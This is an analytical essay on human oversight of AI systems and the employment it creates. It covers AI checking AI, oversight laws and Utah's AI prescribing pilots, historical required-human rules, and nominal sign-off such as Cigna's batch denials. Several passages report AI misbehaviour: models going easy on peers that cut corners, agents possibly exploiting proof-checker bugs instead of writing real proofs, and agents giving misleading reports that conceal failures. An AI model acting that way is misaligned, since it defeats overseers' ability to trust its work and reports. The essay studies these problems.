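Some evidence suggests that models judge their own output too kindly. In a 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues, quoted by Noahpinion, language models screening job applicants preferred résumés they had written, even when the content was equally good. The researchers put the bias against human-written résumés at 67 to 82 percent and found ways to reduce self-preference by about half. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also quoted there, found that models often cut corners when reviewing the work of other models that had done the same.

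However, a model that prefers its own style won't necessarily miss its own errors. It might choose a résumé it had written over others and still flag the wrong dates in it. Comparisons between AI and human work are also less useful when the judge is an AI. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's comments on draft papers to those of paid experts. The two models may favour the same kind of comment, although former journal editors also preferred the AI feedback.

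Some of the best results for AI overseers provide little evidence about whether they share the errors of the models they check. Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers, but researchers had planted those commands, so they weren't Claude's own mistakes. In TasteVal, the auditor was a version of Opus 5.5, and it found no cheating in the official submissions from Opus 5.5 or the other leading models. Because people checked only what the auditor flagged, we can't tell whether there was no cheating or the auditor missed it.

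A firm can look for a blind spot that its models share without checking everything by hand. If 60 errors remain among the insurer's 10,000 claims, a random sample of 500 will contain about three, and checking it costs $1,500. Once a reviewer sees that the models mishandle claims in a foreign currency, for example, the insurer can send all such claims to her or use a different kind of model for them. On present evidence, shared errors therefore create work for a fairly small number of skilled auditors. They would create many jobs only where the blind spots were large and too varied for anyone to describe.

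### Who checks the checker

Smith objected in Noahpinion that somebody still has to check the last AI system in a line of checkers. Machine-checked proof offers one way to end this regress. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that bugs in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, became a worry in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. One response was to build more checkers, of which there are now 36, in the hope that they would not all have the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false statement. That proof depends on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so the regress ends with a few assumptions that mathematicians have examined for about a century. A checker like this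 takes very few people to maintain, and everybody can use it.

Most work has no such foundation, but each layer of checking can be much smaller than the one below. Suppose an AI system checks a billion decisions a year, a second system rechecks 1 percent of them, and people recheck one in a thousand of those. People then recheck 10,000 decisions. At six minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or about 60 percent of one full-time job. Their sample would give a good estimate of how often the systems make ordinary mistakes. It would be useless for catching rare disasters, since a fault that occurs once in a million decisions has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in it.

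The regress also applies to people. The insurer's checker has a manager and the manager has an auditor, but the company stops adding checks when another would cost more than it saves. The argument therefore supports a few jobs near the top, for people who can halt a system when the sample looks bad, but it does not by itself explain why the last checker has to be human.

### Knowing what people want

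Smith claims that people know best what they want, which makes them the final authority on whether work is good, however capable the machine. He concedes that an AI system might one day predict people's wishes better than they can, but expects a system that powerful to have goals of its own. He also distinguishes what people want from what will make them happy, which he accepts they often judge poorly.

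The evidence on choosing research questions fits his view for now. But a model that agrees with researchers 60 percent of the time could improve, and the researchers themselves often disagree with each other. Firms also predict what customers want from their past purchases, without employing anyone to ask each customer.

People would still have a reason to decide for themselves even if AI could predict their choices perfectly. If a system could predict with 99 percent accuracy whether a patient would choose surgery, most patients would still expect to be asked. This is a much stronger argument for a right to decide than for employing people as overseers.

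Paid oversight work arises mainly where people's wants conflict. A hospital's scheduling system might be able to shorten patients' waiting times by giving nurses less regular shifts. The system could describe the trade-off accurately, but somebody with authority would have to hear from both groups and choose. The hospital would probably give that task to an existing manager, who might spend a few days a year on it.

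## Jobs that exist because a rule requires a human

A law can create a job for a checker whose work does not pay for itself. When the insurer's checker caught only 10 percent of errors, each check saved $1 and cost $3, so the insurer stopped checking. Suppose a law now requires a person to check every claim and fines the insurer $100 for each one it skips. If inspectors discover one skipped check in 20, skipping a check costs $5 on average and the insurer hires the checker again. If they discover one in 100, the expected fine is $1 and breaking the law is still cheaper.

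The insurer could also go back to settling claims by hand. The law would then protect the claims handlers' old jobs without creating any oversight work.

### What the required person is for

Faas and colleagues separate practical, ethical and legal reasons for human oversight. For predicting jobs, it is more useful to ask whether lawmakers want a person there to provide safety, to make the decision, to be held responsible, or simply to have a job.

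A safety rule that requires a person to catch the machine's errors loses its purpose once the machine performs as well without one. A right to a human decision does not depend on accuracy in this way. Someone refused a loan may want to explain unusual circumstances to a person even if the machine makes fewer mistakes on average.

Very few people are needed to take responsibility for AI decisions, because one signature can cover thousands of them and a company can be liable instead of an employee. For example, under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (2026), Nolla, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, may not use its terms of service to exclude its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

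Individual liability can still add hours of work. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study of how people judge malpractice cases. About 75 percent sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after an AI system had flagged it, and 53 percent sided against one who read it both before and after. A hospital that fears lawsuits might therefore pay for both readings, though no law requires the first.

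Lawmakers seldom admit that protecting employment is their main aim, so it is hard to tell which rules exist for this reason. The Chinese rule requiring one remote operator for every three driverless taxis was partly meant to protect jobs. The case for such a rule doesn't depend on evidence that the person improves anything, but the rule fails if one person can satisfy it for a thousand machines.

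### Approval of each decision, or the power to step in

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides medical AI into five levels of autonomy. The most important boundary for employment is between the third and fourth levels. Up to the third, a person must give informed authorisation in each case before the system acts, but from the fourth the system acts within set limits without case-by-case authorisation.

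Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly requires only that people be able to step in when "high-risk" systems are used, such as those for hiring, credit and education. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a number of overseers or requires anyone to approve each output, except for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, although the law exempts some police and border uses.

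These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Any hiring that Article 14 causes will probably come later than firms had planned.

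Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A company can comply by involving a person in every such decision, or by using an exception and keeping a few people to handle complaints. The article does not specify what qualifications these people need.

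Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with rules that define human involvement more clearly but require it in advance less often. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal characteristics. The Act permits most solely automated decisions, provided that people can get an explanation, object and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

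Some American medical rules require the person checking the AI to be a licensed professional. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. AI may approve treatment on its own, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may refuse, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity, and only after considering the patient's own history. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars therapists from using AI to produce treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

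| Rule | Who must be involved | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A competent, trained person with authority | Able to step in during use; two people confirm each biometric match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, with no set qualification | In each significant decision, or on request where an exception applies |
| UK Act of 2025 | A person, with no set qualification | Mostly on request |
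| California, medical necessity | A licensed, clinically competent professional | Each refusal, delay or change |
| Illinois, therapy | A licensed professional | Each AI-written treatment plan |

These differences greatly affect employment. Suppose a health insurer handles a million requests a year and each review takes six minutes. If a person must review every request, the insurer needs about 59 full-time reviewers. If only refusals need review and the AI proposes refusing 10 percent of requests, the insurer needs six. If a person reviews a case only when the patient asks, and patients ask in 1 percent of cases, the work takes less than one full-time reviewer.

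### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI can prescribe a topical treatment for mild to moderate acne after patients answer questions and scan their faces. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), which covers an earlier Utah pilot, reports that state and federal law do not ordinarily allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Nolla's agreement lasts 12 months and is expressly not an endorsement by the state.

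The pilot has three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient. Then, up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the final stage, a doctor reviews a monthly sample of 10 percent, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. If each review takes five minutes and costs the company $10, an invented but plausible figure, the human time per patient falls like this:

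| Stage | Reviews per patient | Doctor's time per patient | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 2, before the prescription goes out | 10 minutes | $20 |
| Up to the 500th patient | 1, afterwards | 5 minutes | $10 |
| After that | 0.1, plus side effects and escalations | 30 seconds, plus those cases | $1, plus those cases |

For 100,000 patients, the first stage's rule would need about ten full-time doctors, and the last stage's sample would need one working half time. Reviewing the extra cases could take more work than reviewing the sample, depending on what Nolla counts as a side effect. Topical acne treatments often irritate the skin. If 30 percent of patients reported irritation as a side effect, doctors would review 37 percent of cases, which would take nearly two of them working full time.

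The company charges $4.99 a month, so the first stage's reviews cost about as much as four months of a patient's subscription. A permanent rule of that kind would probably raise the price or end the service before it created many jobs. The temporary rule creates very little work, because the first two stages take about 50 hours of doctors' time in total. One full-time doctor could take 34 such products a year through both stages.

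To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Meeting the requirement for no serious events would be weak evidence of safety at this scale. If the true rate were one patient in 500, there would still be about a 37 percent chance of seeing no such events in the first 500 patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That should help with common mistakes, but a test on past cases cannot show how patients would react to the AI's prescriptions.

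### Trust can grow slowly

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic suggests that the first stage can last a long time. Doctronic's AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions for $4 each. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a similar plan, in which a doctor verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent are sampled after that. The pilot began in January 2026, and Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

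The early results also show how much the choice of test matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew, and that in 97 percent of cases either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. Under a 95 percent threshold like Nolla's, Doctronic would fail on the first measure and pass on the second. The sample was small, and doctors can be wrong when they disagree with an AI system.

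Utah may soon write a stricter definition of review into law. Nonalgorithmic describes a November 2026 draft that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so the last two stages of Nolla's pilot would fail the test. An arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it would also fail, although the EU's Article 14 requires roughly that kind of power to stop an output.

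According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft also doesn't count a review if the clinician is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge the case. This condition could create the most work, because if a court decided that a proper review takes five minutes, a doctor could approve no more than 12 outputs an hour, however good the AI became. But the draft would allow systems to work without such review under temporary agreements like Nolla's, which companies would have a strong incentive to seek.

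### Firemen without fires

Some earlier rules and agreements kept people beside machines for decades, while others lasted only a few years.

| Required person | How long the requirement lasted | What ended it or kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Fireman on American diesel locomotives | From 1937 until 1964 for most freight and yard jobs | Arbitration that Congress imposed |
| Lift operator | Varied by city and building | Better automatic controls, labour costs and changes in local rules |
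| Flight engineer on large American airliners | 1948 to the mid-1960s as a rule based on weight | A test of the crew's workload replaced it |
| Two pilots on airliners | Still in force | No proof that one pilot is as safe |
| Safety driver in California's autonomous test cars | 2014 to 2018 | Permits for driverless testing |

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to shovel coal, but diesels did not. In 1937 the railways nevertheless agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesels, and some states had laws that required full crews. The union argued that a second person kept a lookout and checked the engine, which would make the job a form of monitoring. The railways said they were paying people for nothing. After a long dispute, Congress sent the question to arbitration in 1963, and the arbitrators let railways eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard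 service. Many firemen with long service kept their posts until they left, and a 1972 agreement phased out most of the remaining jobs. Meanwhile, the railways had to compete with lorries, which needed only one driver each.

Lift operators lasted for decades after inventors built the first push-button lifts in the 1890s. Some cities required attendants, and passengers' fear of riding alone probably also protected the job. A strike by operators and other building staff in New York in 1945 gave landlords a reason to want lifts that worked without operators, and fully automatic systems for busy buildings arrived around 1950. The job eventually disappeared despite the rules, and the economist James Bessen later found that it was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census to disappear mainly because of automation.

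Airliners no longer have to carry a flight engineer, but they still need a second pilot. From 1948, American rules required a flight engineer on aircraft above 80,000 pounds, whatever equipment they carried. Regulators replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload in the 1960s, and in 1981 a presidential task force accepted that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets. The case for keeping the second pilot is stronger, because the autopilot cannot yet do everything needed if the only pilot collapses. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that, in current cockpits, leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise could not be shown to be as safe as having two.

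California's safety drivers had legal protection for the shortest time. The state's 2014 rules required a trained person in the driver's seat of every autonomous test car. From April 2018, a company could apply to test without one if it met other conditions, including a communication link to a remote operator. The human overseer then worked remotely and was responsible for many more vehicles.

A rule that requires a human can survive long after its original reason has weakened. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own tanks in 1949 and Oregon did so in 1951, both citing fire safety. Self-service petrol stations became normal almost everywhere else in the United States without an obvious wave of fires, but Oregon kept its ban, with some exceptions, until 2023, and New Jersey still had one in 2025. The attendants kept their jobs partly because many residents liked the service and the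 extra cost was too small for most to complain about.

The design of each rule seems to matter, though a handful of cases cannot establish a general law. The firemen's agreement had no test that would end it, so ending it took an act of Congress. Utah's pilot programs are closer to California's approach because they state in advance what would make the required doctor unnecessary.

### The case for reserving decisions for people

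The best argument for these rules is that many firms do not pay for all of their AI's mistakes. The insurer's customers, for example, bore most of the losses. Such firms have a weak incentive to check their AI's work, and requiring a check can make up for that if it catches enough errors.

Rules can also give people time to find out how good a system is. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a health conference in New York that nobody knows whether 95 percent accuracy, or even 80 percent, is good enough for a system that detects sepsis. He pointed out that even renewing a prescription can be risky if the patient's latest blood test calls for a different dose. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares letting AI prescribe to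 granting it a medical licence. Bressman does not necessarily oppose this, but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board went further and recommended in a letter that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, arguing that a prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctors know more than most people about what can go wrong with a renewal, but they also benefit from rules that reserve prescribing for doctors. Doctronic benefits from relaxing those rules, so neither side's opinion can replace data on patient outcomes.

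The case for a right to a human decision does not depend on such data. If a court or a welfare office owes people a hearing by a human, a more accurate machine does not fulfill that duty. The duty could support some jobs indefinitely, though probably only for decisions people care about enough to contest.

### The case against

A required check takes time that the checker could spend on something else. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that the state has long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Nolla's medical adviser asks whether dermatologists should spend their days on basic acne or on melanoma. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is sound wherever qualified people are scarce. If a doctor would catch almost nothing in five minutes on an acne case but could use that time to find a cancer in another patient, the rule makes patients as a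 group less safe.

Fixed rules also make it harder to learn which checks work. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that supervised trials reveal which steps protect patients and which only add delay. A trial can do this only if it is large enough and compares outcomes with and without the step. A pilot that reports only how often the AI agreed with doctors cannot show whether the doctors' approval prevented any harm.

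Requiring human checks can be an expensive way to protect employment. A million of the weak checks a year, each costing $3 and saving $1, would employ 59 people at a net cost of $2 million, or about $34,000 per job. Society could instead spend most of that money on retraining the same people or paying them to do work that somebody needs. Supporters of required checks could answer that governments rarely pay such compensation, and that many people would rather have a job than a government payment.

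Instead of reserving a task for humans, a rule can make companies liable for what their AI does. The Center for Data Innovation reports that companies such as Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's clinical outputs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would license companies to treat patients through AI without a person supervising each case. A company could move beyond a provisional licence only if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. But if the state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would get its provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Patients would have someone to sue, but perhaps little protection before any harm occurred.

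### Competition from places without the rule

A place that requires a human may lose business or public money to one that does not. A bill drafted by US senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. If it passed, states that required a doctor could miss out on those payments.

So far, though, states have not rushed to remove people. Tanner reports that they had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026, and the bills in Idaho and Iowa based on earlier versions of the Cicero model did not pass.

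A rule withstands outside competition better when it applies based on where the customer is. American states generally regulate medicine according to where the patient is, so a company cannot escape California's requirements for patients there by moving its servers to Arizona. The GDPR likewise covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Such rules can apply to every seller, so they do not put local firms at a disadvantage.

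Rules about how a firm produces something for export protect jobs much less. If one country required a programmer to approve every line of AI-written code, its software companies would have to pay for approvals that their foreign rivals would not need. Customers abroad would see only the higher price, and some of the companies would leave. Required oversight jobs are therefore most secure in services that people receive where they live, such as medicine, welfare and local transport. Even these jobs may move, because a law that requires a qualified reviewer does not always require one who lives nearby.

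## Real control and nominal sign-off

Nominal sign-off is formal approval by someone who has no practical effect on the outcome, even if the law requires that approval. Meaningful control means the person can understand, judge and change what the system does, and has the time and motive to do so. Some oversight is neither. For example, a checker who refused one claim in ten at random would affect many outcomes without controlling the system in any useful sense.

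### Four conditions for the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it means | How the insurer's checker could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal power** | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Her "reject" button adds a note to the file, but the payment goes out anyway |
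| **Epistemic access** | She knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | She sees the proposed payment but not the invoice |
| **Self-control** | She can decide on any available action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to follow what she is reading |
| **Fitting intentions** | She wants to do what the role is for | She cares about clearing the queue and not about whether the claims are right |

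Sterz and colleagues call a button like the one in the first row a "pseudo-option". A button that stops a whole production line at great expense is different because it works, even if nobody wants to press it. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. That is sensible, but anyone writing a rule still has to decide how much to require, which is the hardest part.

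On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A checker who cannot see the invoice therefore cannot oversee the payment effectively and is not morally to blame if it is wrong. An employer who gives her a job she cannot do has no good claim to hold her responsible for the result.

### Control by somebody else

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but extend the idea of meaningful human control to self-driving cars and other systems. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

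Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and would have acted differently if these had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A checker who approves a thousand correct claims may be no better, because she might have approved a wrong one too.

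Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, the condition isn't met because no single person understands both.

The two accounts differ over who must have control. Sterz and colleagues assess the person in the oversight job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be under meaningful control because of its designers or commanders, even if the operator contributes nothing.

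The two accounts also differ over bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues would not call someone an effective overseer if he used his position to keep people of colour out of a university. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control, which is why the commander is culpable. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions are the better guide to whether a particular job involves control, but tracking and tracing are more useful for finding out who has control when the person in that job does not.

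### Tests an outsider can apply

An inspector cannot observe somebody's knowledge or intentions directly, but can look for evidence of them.

| Test | What to record | Sign of nominal sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | How long the person spends, compared with how long a careful colleague needs | Less time than it takes to read the case |
| Overrides | How often the person refuses, and how often refusals and approvals turn out to be right | Refusals are no better than chance |
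| Independent information | What evidence the person consults that the system did not produce | Only the system's own summary |
| Authority to stop | Whether a refusal or halt takes effect in a drill | It does nothing, or needs a superior's consent |
| Consequences | What happens to the pay, ratings and careers of people who refuse | They do worse than people who approve |

A very short review can show that a person did not check, but a long one doesn't prove that she did. Independent information matters more as systems become better at explaining themselves. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, including reports that conceal failures. If an agent reports that it paid the right supplier, an overseer who also looks at the bank statement knows much more than one who reads only the report.

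Even small consequences may discourage refusals. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. An employer could reduce this effect by also requiring written reasons for a random sample of approvals.

### Why the override rate proves little

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some of the guidance warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as fully automated. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the rate alone cannot confirm it. Suppose three checkers each review 10,000 claims and refuse 100 of them:

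| Checker | Wrong settlements | Refusals | Errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Careless, with a bad system | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuses at random, with a good system | 100 | 100 | About 1 | About 1% |

All three checkers have an override rate of 1 percent. A rule requiring more refusals would make the careful checker reject good settlements, while the random one could comply by rejecting more of them at random. To tell the checkers apart, somebody has to review a sample of their approvals and refusals, or plant errors and count how many each one stops.

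A high override rate can also mislead. London's police tested cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list, and officers decided whether each match was good enough to act on. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray evaluated six of the trials, in which the system produced 42 matches that they could assess. The officers rejected 16, or 38 percent. They accepted the other 26, but lost four of those people in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, only eight were the right person.

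As Green puts it, the officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Even if every rejection was right, they caught only 16 of the 30 known errors, and nobody can be sure about those 16 because the people walked on without anyone checking who they were. The officers had real authority and could look at the person as well as the computer's match, so their review was more than nominal sign-off, but it was poor quality control. Acting on doubtful matches could be justified if, as the police might argue, stopping the wrong person is better than missing a dangerous one, but that would not justify presenting the officer's decision as reliable confirmation.

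American judges have even more independence. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and that they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges clearly affect the outcome, but it is harder to know whether each refusal to release was a mistake, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

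### Denials signed in batches

The best-documented case of apparent sign-off concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether the diagnosis on a medical bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is not, a company doctor signs the denial.

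According to company documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

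Cigna (2023) disputes this account, saying that PxDx is software but neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its fuller reply, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx, that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients have already been treated by then. If that rate held in those two months, the software handled about five million claims and doctors signed only the 300,000 that it did not pay. Cigna also says that its doctors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, but it does not say how long a review takes.

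If Cigna is right about the software, its doctors were not overseeing AI in the strict sense. But the tests also apply to a simple matching program, and on ProPublica's evidence the doctors failed at least two. They spent too little time on each case to read anything, and former employees said the doctors never saw the patient's records. The doctors also received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slow, even if nothing rewarded them for denying claims.

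Patients who appealed had a better chance of a real review, but not always at the first attempt. Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that had confirmed one patient's vitamin D deficiency, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency. An outside doctor then read the patient's medical record and found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never get a second look.

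Patients sued Cigna, and in 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge held that an algorithm's decision does not meet that promise merely because "a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even be overseeing the algorithm. The court had to treat the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so it made no finding about what Cigna's doctors actually did.

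The order also shows how hard it is to prove nominal sign-off from outside. Cigna produced evidence that the claims of three of the six patients had never gone through PxDx. Those patients had no evidence to the contrary, and the judge ruled that they could not sue over its use. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that plaintiffs in similar cases have the same difficulty. The insurer holds the records that would settle the matter, though courts can sometimes force it to release them. UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information in a lawsuit over its nH Predict algorithm, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

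### How a required human can protect a bad system

Green thinks requirements for human oversight can do harm even when everybody obeys them. By oversight he means human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, which is mainly approving. His argument has four steps:

1. People are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations of its output often do not help.
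2. Requiring a person to review the output therefore does little to prevent harm.
3. The requirement nevertheless reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies can adopt systems that they could not otherwise justify.
4. When something goes wrong, blame falls on front-line staff instead of the leaders and suppliers who chose and built the system.

One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change some sentences, errors in the score matter, and the judge's discretion does not reliably correct them.

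The first step is well supported for risk scores and similar predictions, where a wrong answer looks like a right one. It is weaker for work where faults are visible, and Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The third step is plausible but hard to test. Testing it would require evidence that agencies would have abandoned particular algorithms if they could not have promised human review, and Green mostly offers examples of officials promising it.

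### Operators who absorb the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the fourth step. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators believed there was too much cooling water and shut off pumps that were supplying it, and part of the reactor core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it primarily on human error.

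In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

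Elish does not claim that operators are blameless, and the Uber case is less clear than Three Mile Island. The driver had a working brake, and there were concerns that she had been looking at her phone. She had causal power, but perhaps not self-control as Sterz and colleagues use the term. They argue that oversight is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. If the driver's job was that dull, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed it.

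Sometimes the company is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. The accidents came to public attention only after months of investigation, and the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents. She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they do not show how common misplaced blame is. At Cigna, patients sued the company rather than the doctors. The doctors' signatures seem to have helped the company satisfy a requirement rather than given it somebody to blame.

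### Better design, better institutions or a named person

One reply to Green is that employers and designers can make oversight work. Faas and colleagues link the four conditions to job design, and suggest that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if the work is motivating and satisfying. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has one answer, the system acts alone; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could not choose outside the set, though this gain came from giving the overseer less freedom.

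Green accepts that better design would probably help somewhat but doubts that it can solve the problem, partly because, as Bainbridge argued, staff have to correct a system their employer chose for outperforming them. He adds that catching every error would not make an unjust use of the technology just. If police should not be scanning everyone's face in the street, having an officer catch every false match only makes the practice harder to oppose.

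He proposes oversight by institutions. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This would move the main human decision to a point where people have time and can still say no. But a review board can approve everything without reading it, so the same tests should apply to the board. The proposal covers only government. A private insurer would need a regulator to play a similar part.

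Others would rely on deterrence, expecting people to check more carefully when their name is on the decision. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that accountability could improve attention, but warn that it could also make people afraid to override the system. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results describe how people felt, not how well they performed, but they suggest that signing off without a meaningful choice creates little sense of responsibility. Deterrence is more promising when the named person is an executive who can change or withdraw the system.

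### Two firms with the same results

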